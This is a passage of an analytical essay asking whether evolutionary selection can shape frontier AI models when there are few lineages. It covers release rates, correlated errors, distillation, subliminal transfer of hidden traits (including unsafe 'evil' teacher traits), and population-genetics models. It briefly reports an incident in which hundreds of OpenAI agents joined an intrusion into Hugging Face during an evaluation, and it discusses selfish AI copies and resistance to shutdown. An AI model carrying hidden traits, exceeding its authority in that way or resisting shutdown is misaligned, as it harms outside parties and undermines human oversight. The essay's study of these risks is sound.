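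The numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. A threefold rise to six releases a year starts from about two. If eight releases fell at random into two equal periods, the later period would contain six or more of them about 14 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide because companies schedule their releases, but it shows how easily a few launches can look like a trend. Google's four releases put it only one behind OpenAI, and SwiftAlerts treats them as a late attempt to catch up.

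The figure for Meta is also wrong. SwiftAlerts and Segreto say Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI's table includes Muse Spark, from 8 April 2026. By that table's scores, Muse Spark was 3.3 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time. DeepSeek V4, which SwiftAlerts does count, was more than 11 points behind when it came out. Including Muse Spark gives Meta one release in the latest four quarters instead of none, which is still a slowdown.

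Later releases weaken the contrast further. OpenAI's first four steps after GPT-5 took 52 or 53 days on average, and its next four averaged about 63. Anthropic's intervals shrank from 111 days to 42 by May 2026, but the two steps from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 averaged more than 76. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days. OpenAI and Anthropic release models much more often than they did in 2024, but there is no good evidence that releases in either company's top model line have kept getting more frequent since the middle of 2026.

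### How often do companies train a new base model?

AI companies produce a new generation far less often than they release models, although the three leading companies seldom disclose the details. Companies that publish their weights are easier to study. Zhipu released GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 between August and December 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that all three used the same training compute, 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The most likely explanation is that they share one base model and differ in the later stages of training, which use less compute.

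DeepSeek shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Between March and December 2025, it released at least five models, each trained with an estimated 3.3 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed in April 2026 with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, more than twice as much as any of them. We would expect this if DeepSeek had extended one base model for about a year and then trained another. The five releases would then count as one base-model generation.

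The closed companies may do the same. Kavukcuoglu described Carbon as "Building on Gemini 4 Argon", as quoted in Hindustan Times's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*, and Jagran Josh reports that Google adapted Neon from Carbon. Argon, Carbon and Neon may therefore descend from one base model. Like their 5.2 successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were one model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

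Without a better measure, we can use whole version numbers as a proxy for new base models. OpenAI has moved up two whole numbers since March 2023, from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and then to GPT-6. Anthropic has moved up four, from Claude 1 to the Claude 5 models, and Google three, from Gemini 1 to Gemini 4. The average interval is about 21 months at OpenAI, 10 at Anthropic and 11 at Google. This count may be too high or too low, because a company may give a new number to a model built on an old base, or train a new base and call the result version 5.5.

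### How long does a model stay in the lead?

Epoch AI counts 17 successive leaders of its index after GPT-4, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was still in front in the June 2026 data. They led for a median of about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84.

A model's average tenure at the top, seven weeks, is close to the time between OpenAI's releases, but a tenure ends when any model takes the lead, whether from a rival or the same developer. OpenAI often overtook its own models, so after GPT-4's long run, a company stayed on top for about 100 days on average, twice as long as a model did.

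The Decoder interprets the shorter tenures as a sign of fiercer competition, but notes that each new leader now improves on the last by a smaller amount. These small improvements make the number of leadership changes less reliable, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. Revised scores can also undo a change of leader, as happened with Claude Fable 5's June 2026 record, which ProPakistani reported as a one-point lead. Counting only statistically clear changes would lengthen several tenures.

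The results also depend on the choice of index. Keenable follows a different one, on which 27 models have taken first place. The time a model spends in first place, like the time between releases, has not shortened steadily. The average gap between the latest five leaders fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 days by July 2026.

A model can also stay in use after it loses the lead. Gemini 4 Carbon topped the Artificial Analysis index when Google released it on 10 November. Eight days later it was fourth, behind Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's own Neon, but it was still Google's flagship for long and difficult projects. Selection would require customers to abandon one model for another, and the time a model spends in the lead measures how close the competition is, not how quickly customers switch.

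### Generations since 2023

The release table and the models that preceded it show how many times each company has replaced its top model. OpenAI has done so 12 times. Four of those replacements took it from GPT-4 through GPT-4o, o1 and o3 to GPT-5, and eight came later. Anthropic has made 13 replacements, six from Claude 1 to Claude Opus 4.1 and seven since. Google has made seven, three from Gemini 1 to Gemini 2.5 and four since. SwiftAlerts' independent count, which ends in June 2026, differs by at most two for each company.

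| Measure | Count since March 2023 | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases by any of seven developers | 67, to July 2026 | 8 days in 2026 |
| New top models in one lineage | OpenAI 12, Anthropic 13, Google 7 | 58, 66 and 128 days since mid-2025 |
| New base models in one lineage, by whole version number | OpenAI 2, Anthropic 4, Google 3 | 10 to 21 months |
| Changes of leading model | 17, to June 2026 | about 7 weeks |

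How much selection could have changed the population depends heavily on the choice of measure. In the earlier example, two variants start out equally common and one spreads 10 percent faster per generation. The faster one would make up 99.8 percent of the population after 67 generations, 76 percent after 12, and 55 percent after two.

The fruit flies in Hendrycks's example evolved noticeably in fewer than 10 generations. OpenAI and Anthropic have passed 10 generations if every new top model counts as one, but no leading company has come close if only new base models count.

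## How independent are the lineages of one another?

Frontier lineages are easy to tell apart but far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI shared so many mistakes that the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent models.

Similarity alone doesn't show that one lineage borrowed from another. When two students give the same wrong answer, one may have copied from the other, or both may have learned from the same textbook or fallen for the same trick question. AI models can resemble each other for any of these reasons.

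### How traits pass between lineages

| Channel | What the other lineage gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Behaviour visible in the outputs, such as reasoning steps, coding habits and style | Weights, original training data, and behaviour that the collected outputs never show |
| Overlapping training text | Facts, phrases and patterns from public text, including text that other models wrote | Anything a company adds in its private later stages of training |
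| Published methods | Training procedures | The data and goals that another company used with them |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including knowledge of what failed | Weights and data, unless someone takes them unlawfully |
| Shared benchmarks | Nothing directly, but developers aim at the same targets | Similarity in whatever the benchmarks don't test |

Staff moves are probably the hardest of these to measure. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, so both lineages began with people who knew how OpenAI trained its models. That knowledge must have spared them some failed experiments, but we can't tell from the moves how much of any model's behaviour came from OpenAI.

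The effect of a published method is easier to test. In 2024, DeepSeek published a training method called GRPO. A model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Hossain and colleagues trained three small open-weight models with GRPO to see whether sharing a method leads models to make the same mistakes. The average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Frontier companies share many other methods, so this result rules out only the simplest version of the idea that shared methods lead to shared mistakes.

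Developers who train towards the same benchmarks may produce similar models without seeing each other's work, just as schools that prepare pupils for the same exam end up teaching similar lessons. This can happen even though the benchmarks themselves transmit nothing from one model to another.

### What rivals take by distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of larger ones. Distillation is contentious when the outputs come from a rival's model.

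Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. More than 13 million of these came from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. MiniMax concentrated on coding and coordinating AI agents, and DeepSeek on reasoning and grading answers. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

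OpenAI made similar accusations that month in a letter to a US congressional committee. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that, according to OpenAI, Chinese developers had moved beyond copying a model's reasoning steps to longer processes that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and further training on preferences. Google DeepMind also reported "intellectual-property theft" but did not name a culprit, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*.

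By October, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic had accused seven (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of another outlet's report, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. Blocking fraudulent accounts would not end distillation, because developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as hard to close.

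The accusers have a commercial interest in restricting these rivals, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models changed. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, a tiny share of the trillions used to train a modern base model. The exchanges could still matter in the later stages of training, which use far less data.

Distillation can also transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, because a developer that wants Claude's coding skill has no reason to collect examples of Claude refusing requests.

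All the companies accused of distillation are Chinese, and none has held Epoch's record. Four of them, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, are among the ten developers within about a year of the leader. If the accusations are true, distillation reduces the independence of those ten much more than that of the three record-holders.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it used only the questions that both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The models chose the same one about 60 percent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 percent of the time, against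 13 percent by chance.

Coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the first dataset, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. That is hard to explain unless both are versions of the same model.

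Accurate models agree partly because of the questions they are tested on. They fail mainly on the hardest questions, which often have one very attractive wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore corrects for how attractive each question's wrong options are before comparing models.

Hossain and colleagues gave newer models a different task, judging which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The equivalent number of independent judges is

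n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4. This discounts for similarity, whereas the effective number of lineages discounts for unequal size. In a wider comparison of six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

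Mistakes in the answer key could produce much of this correlation. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 percent of the questions, and each model independently misjudges 5 percent. On a question with a wrong key, every model that judges correctly is marked wrong. The models would appear about 91 percent accurate, with errors correlated at about 0.4, even though their actual errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random changes to the key barely changed the correlation among their weaker models. But those models make many more errors of their own, so the result may not hold for the frontier models.

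Bad answer keys can't fully explain why models' errors are correlated, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. An audit flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error by only about 5 percent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. Common training text would explain this better than copying between particular companies.

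Forecasting gives the highest error correlations between lineages, but the least convincing evidence that they depend on one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. But two strangers who both give a 50 percent chance of heads for every coin toss also make identical errors, because their identical forecasts are scored against the same outcomes.

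### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Good models tend to agree when a question has one right answer, so similarity is stronger evidence against independence when there are many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses per request from each model. It measured similarity by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Average similarity between different models was 0.71 to 0.82, whereas responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

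*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that unrelated requests are a weak comparison, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of response pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold that Jiang and colleagues used for strong similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 other models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river.

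The original experiment didn't compare the models with people, who might also write about rivers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added that comparison. Of 253 pairs among 23 models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. This is the best evidence that the models are unusually alike, but it doesn't show whether the similarity comes from copying or from shared training text.

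### Can outputs reveal a model's family?

Models still differ enough for their outputs to show where they came from. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 25 features of their writing. Variety of vocabulary differed nearly twice as much between responses from different models as between repeated responses from one model. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models from the same family tend to cluster in their use of language.

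Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, used such differences to draw family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. They borrowed a method from population genetics, treating each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They settled on 128 unfinished pieces of text, which each model continued 32 times. The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²),

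where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to a continuation, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. If one model continues a sentence with "mat" 80 percent of the time and "rug" 20 percent, while another splits evenly between them, S is 0.86 for that sentence. Identical models score 1, and models with no continuation in common score 0. An algorithm then turns the similarities into a tree. For five models from the Mistral family, the tree had the same branches as the documented history.

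Later work supports the idea that models carry traces of the models they descend from. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree of 305 models and detected some undocumented relationships. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examined how 56 models from seven families process text from layer to layer. Each family had a distinct pattern, and fine-tuned or compressed versions tended to keep the pattern of their source model.

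A lineage tree gives each model a single line of ancestors. If MiniMax trained on Claude's answers, its model has two sources, and a tree can't show both. It is also hard to tell which model descends from which. Ogawa and Sakuma (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, note that earlier methods using only outputs could test pairs of models or draw trees without a direction. Their method recovers direction, but it needs the probabilities each model assigns to given text, and they tested it on trees grown from three base models.

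### Can a model inherit hidden traits?

Distillation might pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

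In the original experiments, this transfer of habits largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Two copies of one network store the same things in the same places, so an adjustment that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other habits. In a network with different starting weights, learning to imitate the numbers doesn't necessarily cause the same change.

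Later researchers found transfer between different base models, but it was usually weak. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in both directions between small Pythia and OLMo models. Among runs that beat every control, the median gain in preference was 2.5 percentage points between those families, compared with 35 points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model.

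When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a base with the teacher no longer gave a consistent advantage. A company can train students this way from its own models or open-weight ones, but a rival's closed model normally provides only text. But ordinary prose may pass on preferences better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites experiments in which prose passed preferences between model families, and rivals who distil Claude collect prose and code.

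Most of these experiments use trivial traits, but Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous one in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. After training on 40,000 unrelated outputs from an "evil" teacher, a student gave unsafe answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a control. More complicated traits may be harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard procedure failed to transmit the belief that AI is superior to humans. The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it often disappeared when they changed just the instructions the student saw before the question.

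### How traits spread through public text

A lineage can pick up another's habits even if nobody tries to copy them, because AI models now write some of the public text that later models learn from. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a simple version of this loop, in which a text generator repeatedly learns from a public collection and writes new text that replaces part of it.

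If nothing filters the new text, a word's share changes only by chance, a process called drift. Its expected share stays the same, but a rare word can vanish because no new text uses it. For a word with share p, the probability that it is absent from M newly written words is (1 − p)ᴹ. A word that occurs once in 10,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 10,000 new words. Riis shows that in the simplest case this drift follows the same equations as a standard model of genetic drift.

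Selection occurs when people and ranking systems publish some texts and discard others. Suppose 1 percent of texts set out an argument in a new way, and editors are twice as likely to publish those texts as any others. If each round replaced the whole collection, more than half of all texts would set out arguments this way after seven rounds.

Riis also proves that a model trained to predict the next word of the published text will learn that text's patterns as closely as its design allows, no matter who wrote it. A habit that began in Gemini could therefore spread to GPT and Claude even if Google gained no customers. Later models can learn to imitate a finished proof but not the failed attempts that led to it, because discarded drafts are not part of the published text.

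These proofs cover generators that look only at the last few words, and Riis doesn't claim that frontier models follow the same equations. Developers also filter their training text and can train unwanted habits out afterwards. The theory is about patterns in text, so a tendency to resist being switched off would spread this way only if people published text that displayed it.

### Fewer variants, but faster spread

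Selection can act only on traits that differ between models. Companies that share training text and imitate one another produce models that differ less than independently developed ones would, which limits what selection can change. How much copying reduces variation depends on the trait, since models that make the same mistakes on a test may still differ in how readily they deceive a user.

However, copying also lets a trait succeed without its lineage winning. If one of four bakeries starts selling sourdough and the other three copy it, all four now sell sourdough and none has closed. Anyone who counted only closures or market shares would miss the change. The small-numbers objection is therefore weaker for traits that are easy to copy. Copying can also start quickly. MiniMax allegedly switched to copying a new Claude model within a day, while Anthropic takes about two months to replace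 its top model. But a copied trait reaches customers only when the copier releases its own model.

Whether copying between lineages favours selfish AIs depends on what developers copy. Mostly they deliberately copy abilities they want, such as coding and reasoning. A selfish tendency would have to come along unnoticed with a useful ability, much as a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a beneficial one. The subliminal-learning experiments make this plausible when a company trains one of its models on the outputs of another with the same base. Between companies with different base models, the effects found so far are mostly small.

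## When does chance outweigh selection in a small population?

Chance outweighs selection when the number of individuals multiplied by the selection coefficient, s, is well below 1. The selection coefficient is the proportional growth advantage of one variant over another per generation. With five lineages and a 10 percent advantage (s = 0.1), the product is 0.5, low enough for chance to matter more than the advantage. The rule comes from population genetics and fits AI companies only roughly, partly because it is unclear what to count as an individual.

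### How far luck moves a share

In a hypothetical town, one of five bakeries sells sourdough. Every year five new tenants take over, and each copies the bread of one of last year's bakeries, picked at random. Several tenants may pick the same bakery. On average one tenant copies the sourdough, but in a given year it could be none or three. The probability that nobody picks it is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, in which case the town loses its sourdough by chance alone.

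Geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher model, after Ronald Fisher and the American geneticist Sewall Wright. Ewens writes in *Mathematical Population Genetics* (2006) that neither man wrote the model down explicitly, but both clearly knew it, because formulas in their work follow from it. Wright's formulas are in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931).

The size of the random changes follows from a short calculation. If sourdough has a share p, each tenant copies it with probability p, and a single such pick has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Variances of independent picks add up, so the number of sourdough bakeries among N has a variance of Np(1 − p). Turning that number into a share means dividing it by N, which divides the variance by N². The typical random change in the share, its standard deviation, is therefore

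√(p(1 − p)/N).

With five bakeries and a share of 20 percent, this is √(0.16/5), or about 18 percentage points. With 500 bakeries it is 1.8 points. Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, calls such changes "accidents of sampling". His formula has 2N where this one has N, because he counts animals and each animal carries two copies of a gene.

### How far selection moves it

Now suppose tenants like sourdough and are 1 + s times as likely to copy a sourdough bakery as any other. Sourdough's average share next year is p(1 + s)/(1 + sp). Subtracting p leaves a gain of about s·p(1 − p) when s is small. For a 10 percent preference and a 20 percent share, the gain is about 1.6 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) appears because selection requires differences between bakeries, and it shrinks to zero when every bakery sells the same bread.

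So the typical random change in one year is about eleven times the change from selection. The tenants' preference lowers the probability that sourdough disappears in the first year only from 33 to 30 percent.

That comparison makes selection look weaker than it is, because random changes vary in direction and partly cancel over the years, while selection always pushes the same way. After t generations, random changes typically add up to about √t times one generation's change, and the effect of selection adds up to about t times. Given enough time, selection would have the larger effect. But before then, chance can leave all five bakeries selling the same bread, with no differences for selection to act on.

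Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out how much selection achieves before that happens. Fixation is the point at which one variant has replaced all others. For a variant with starting share p, the probability of fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)),

where e is about 2.718 and N again counts single copies. Without any advantage, this probability is simply p. When Ns is small, selection raises it by about N times the gain of the first generation, or N·s·p(1 − p). In other words, selection gets roughly N generations of work done before luck closes the contest. In the five-bakery town that comes to 5 × 1.6, or 8 points, so sourdough's chance of taking over rises from 20 percent to about 28.

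The N times s rule follows from this. Because 1 − p is less than 1, the addition to p can't exceed Ns times p. If Ns is 0.05, an advantage raises the chance of winning by at most a twentieth of what luck alone would give. If Ns is 10, the approximation no longer holds and selection largely decides the outcome, at least when the favoured variant isn't rare. Only the product matters, so ten individuals with a 10 percent advantage are in much the same position as 1,000 with a 0.1 percent advantage.

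### The probability of winning

In 1958 the statistician P. A. P. Moran changed the Wright–Fisher model so that individuals die and reproduce one at a time. In the town, one bakery closes when its lease ends, and the new tenant copies a bakery chosen with a slight bias towards sourdough. This fits AI companies a little better, since they don't all replace their models on the same day. *Environmental fitness heterogeneity in the Moran process* notes that fixation probabilities can be calculated exactly in Moran's model but only approximated in the Wright–Fisher model.

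Write r for 1 + s. However many bakeries sell sourdough, the next change in their number is r times as likely to be a gain as a loss. It follows that each extra bakery adds less to sourdough's chance of winning than the one before, by a factor of 1/r. With r = 1.1 and five bakeries, the five additions are in the proportions 1, 0.91, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.68, which sum to 4.17. Together they must take the probability from 0 (no sourdough anywhere) to 1 (sourdough everywhere), so the first bakery is worth 1/4.17, or 0.24. The general formula for a variant that starts with one individual is

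fixation probability = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

| Growth advantage of the variant | Among 5 | Among 10 | Among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent disadvantage | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.000003 |
| None (luck alone) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 percent | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 10 percent | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.091 |
| 100 percent | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A single variant with a 10 percent advantage takes over more often in a population of five than in one of 100, because it starts as a fifth of the smaller population and would take over a fifth of the time without the advantage. The advantage itself has less effect in the smaller population, multiplying the variant's chances by 1.2 among five and by nine among 100.

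A variant's success is therefore weaker evidence that its traits helped when the population is small. Suppose a trait is equally likely to give a 10 percent advantage or none. If a single variant with the trait takes over a population of 100, the probability that the trait helped rises from 50 to 90 percent. If it takes over a population of five, the probability rises only to 55 percent.

Moran's model gives 24 percent, while Kimura's approximation for the Wright–Fisher model gives almost 29, because chance has a larger effect in Moran's model. Some bakeries lose their lease almost at once, while others last for many rounds and are copied repeatedly, so variation disappears twice as fast per generation as in Wright's model. Selection therefore adds about 4 points instead of 8. This difference is too small to change the conclusion for five individuals.

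Neither model requires sexual reproduction. Kimura notes that his formula also holds for asexual organisms, and *Cancer Evolution* describes both models as standard tools for studying tumour cells, which multiply by dividing.

### Few generations limit selection even without luck

In a very large population, random changes cancel out, and the odds of the favoured variant (its share divided by everyone else's) multiply by r every generation. If the variant starts with a 20 percent share, or odds of 1 to 4, and r = 1.1, ten generations multiply its odds by 2.59 and bring its share to 39 percent. It passes 50 percent in the 15th generation and 90 percent in the 38th. None of the three leading companies has replaced its top model even 15 times since March 2023. A larger population would make the variant's growth more reliable but no faster.

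In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT derive a similar limit. The expected wait before a favoured type overtakes a more common one is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by the difference in growth rates. In their simulations, humans first control which AIs can replicate and then stop. The median time for the population to approach the mix that selection favours ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Lo and Zhao assume a generation lasts between three months and a year, so even the fastest case would take about 150 years.

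### What counts as chance for an AI company

A chance event, in this sense, can still have a cause. The pipe that closed a bakery burst for a reason unrelated to the bread.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within a week. If they had left, a dispute over how the company was run might have broken up the field's leading lineage, regardless of GPT-4's traits.

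Courts and governments can have similar effects. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which restricted supplies to Chinese developers because of where they were rather than how their models behaved. That June, a US judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

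All the lineages involved survived, so these cases show how chance could remove a frontier lineage, not that it has done so.

Whether an event counts as chance also depends on the trait. The copyright ruling put pressure on companies that had used pirated books, so it was selection against that practice, but it was chance with respect to a trait such as willingness to be switched off. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 incident in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a capability evaluation took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. If customers left OpenAI because of that behaviour, their departure would be selection against it.

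### How many individuals are there?

The value of N in the formulas depends on what counts as an individual. If companies are the individuals, N is about five, and chance should typically move a 20 percent market share by 18 points per generation. If customers are the individuals and ten million of them choose independently, the same formula predicts a swing of about 0.01 points. Chance would also be negligible if the individuals were the millions of running copies.

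None of these describes a real market very well, because a company's market share isn't a random draw of copies. Many customers keep the same supplier out of habit or because they have built their software around one model, so shares are steadier than five random picks would be. Shares still vary more than they would with millions of independent choices, because customers also move in blocks, as when a large employer changes supplier for its whole staff.

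The formula used earlier for judges that make the same mistakes also applies here if ρ is the average correlation between the fates of two individuals. A million copies with a correlation of 0.01 produce as much random variation as about 100 independent copies, and with a correlation of 0.1, as much as about ten. This equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many copies there are. If four lineages of equal size each have millions of copies that always survive or disappear together, the average correlation across all pairs is about 0.25, and the equivalent number is four.

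Wright made the related point that an animal population's effective size is often much smaller than its head count, partly because some parents leave far more offspring than others. This difference is far greater among frontier models than among almost all animals. One decision by a company can replace millions of copies of an old model with copies of a single new one.

So counting copies refutes the small-numbers objection only for a trait that differs between copies and for which people keep or drop each copy separately. If a company builds a trait into every copy, the number of companies is much closer to the right N.

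In Moran's model, a copy of some surviving individual fills every vacancy, so N stays the same. Neither feature has a good counterpart in AI. When an AI company closes, its customers move to the remaining companies and N falls, which gives chance more influence in the next round.

In the models, fixation is also final, or nearly so, because new variants are rare. Wright gives typical mutation rates of one in 100,000 per generation or less. An AI developer can alter a trait in every release, so even a trait that all lineages shared could disappear a few months later. Wright observed that selection becomes less effective in a small population while mutation remains as strong. In AI, this would make developers' changes more important relative to selection, but those changes are deliberate, whereas mutations are random and more often harmful than useful.

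### Advantages that come and go

A large N doesn't guarantee that the better variant wins, because its advantage may vary over time. Customers might reward bold AI agents one year and cautious ones the next, after a well-publicised accident. Kimura analysed this case too. If the average advantage is small compared with its variance across generations, even a very large population can lose a variant that is better on average.

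In Kimura's example, the average advantage is a tenth of that variance and the variant starts with a share of 1 percent. The advantage could, for example, average 1 percent and typically swing by about 32 percentage points either way. The variant then has about a 3 percent chance of taking over. With a steady advantage, it would almost certainly take over from the same start, provided the population was large enough for 1 percent to mean many individuals.

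The swings in this example are extreme, and nobody has measured how much the market value of a trait such as caution varies between AI generations. Still, the example shows that millions of copies do not guarantee reliable selection.

### When copies fail together

Lo and Zhao build their theory on this kind of shared risk. They assume that each lineage has so many copies that individual luck averages out. The only randomness left comes from shocks that hit every copy in the same generation, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, an interruption in the supply of hardware or energy, or a coordinated shutdown. Copies of one model are especially exposed to such shocks because they have the same weights and often run on the same systems.

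In the model, each copy either helps humans, which slows its growth, or puts all its resources into making more copies. After a shock, humans restore copies, preferably those that have helped them. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each generation has a 5 percent chance of a shock, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent. Humans restore only helpful copies, and copies can't restore themselves. A lineage that never helps grows fastest in normal times but disappears in the first shock. Long-run growth is highest for a lineage in which half the copies help.

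Over a short period, the outcome depends on when the first shock arrives. The chance of ten generations without a shock is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If two lineages started at equal size, the one that never helps would by then be 1.67 times as large as its half-helpful rival. Someone who saw only those ten generations would conclude that competition favours selfishness. The chance of 100 generations without a shock is about 0.6 percent, so a record that long would almost always show the opposite. Chance matters here, even with unlimited copies, because there are few independent shocks.

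The favourable result for helpful AIs depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If humans restore copies without regard to how they behaved, the model favours no helping at all. Lo and Zhao also call the probability of a shock highly uncertain, because there is no record of a failure eliminating every copy that humans did not restore. They try values from 0.1 to 5 percent per generation. At 0.1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that ten generations pass without a shock.

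A mixed lineage also has an advantage only if its copies act independently, so that some are helping whenever a shock arrives. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all copies do the same thing in each generation. Mixing then offers no protection, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. Real copies are probably between these extremes, because they share weights but have different instructions and tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents joined the intrusion and hundreds did not.

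The theory also does not closely match today's market. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that it leaves out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI, and those organisations currently decide which models get copied.

### What holds without the formulas

Ewens writes that nobody pretends nature follows such models at all closely, and AI companies fit them less well than fruit flies do. The probability of 0.24 is therefore not a forecast for any company. But luck averages out only over many independent outcomes, and a handful of companies provides too few. This is true whatever the cause, such as a court ruling or a power failure, and whether companies lose their place one at a time or all at once.

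The slow effect of a modest advantage doesn't depend on a theory of luck at all, because it is simply compound growth.

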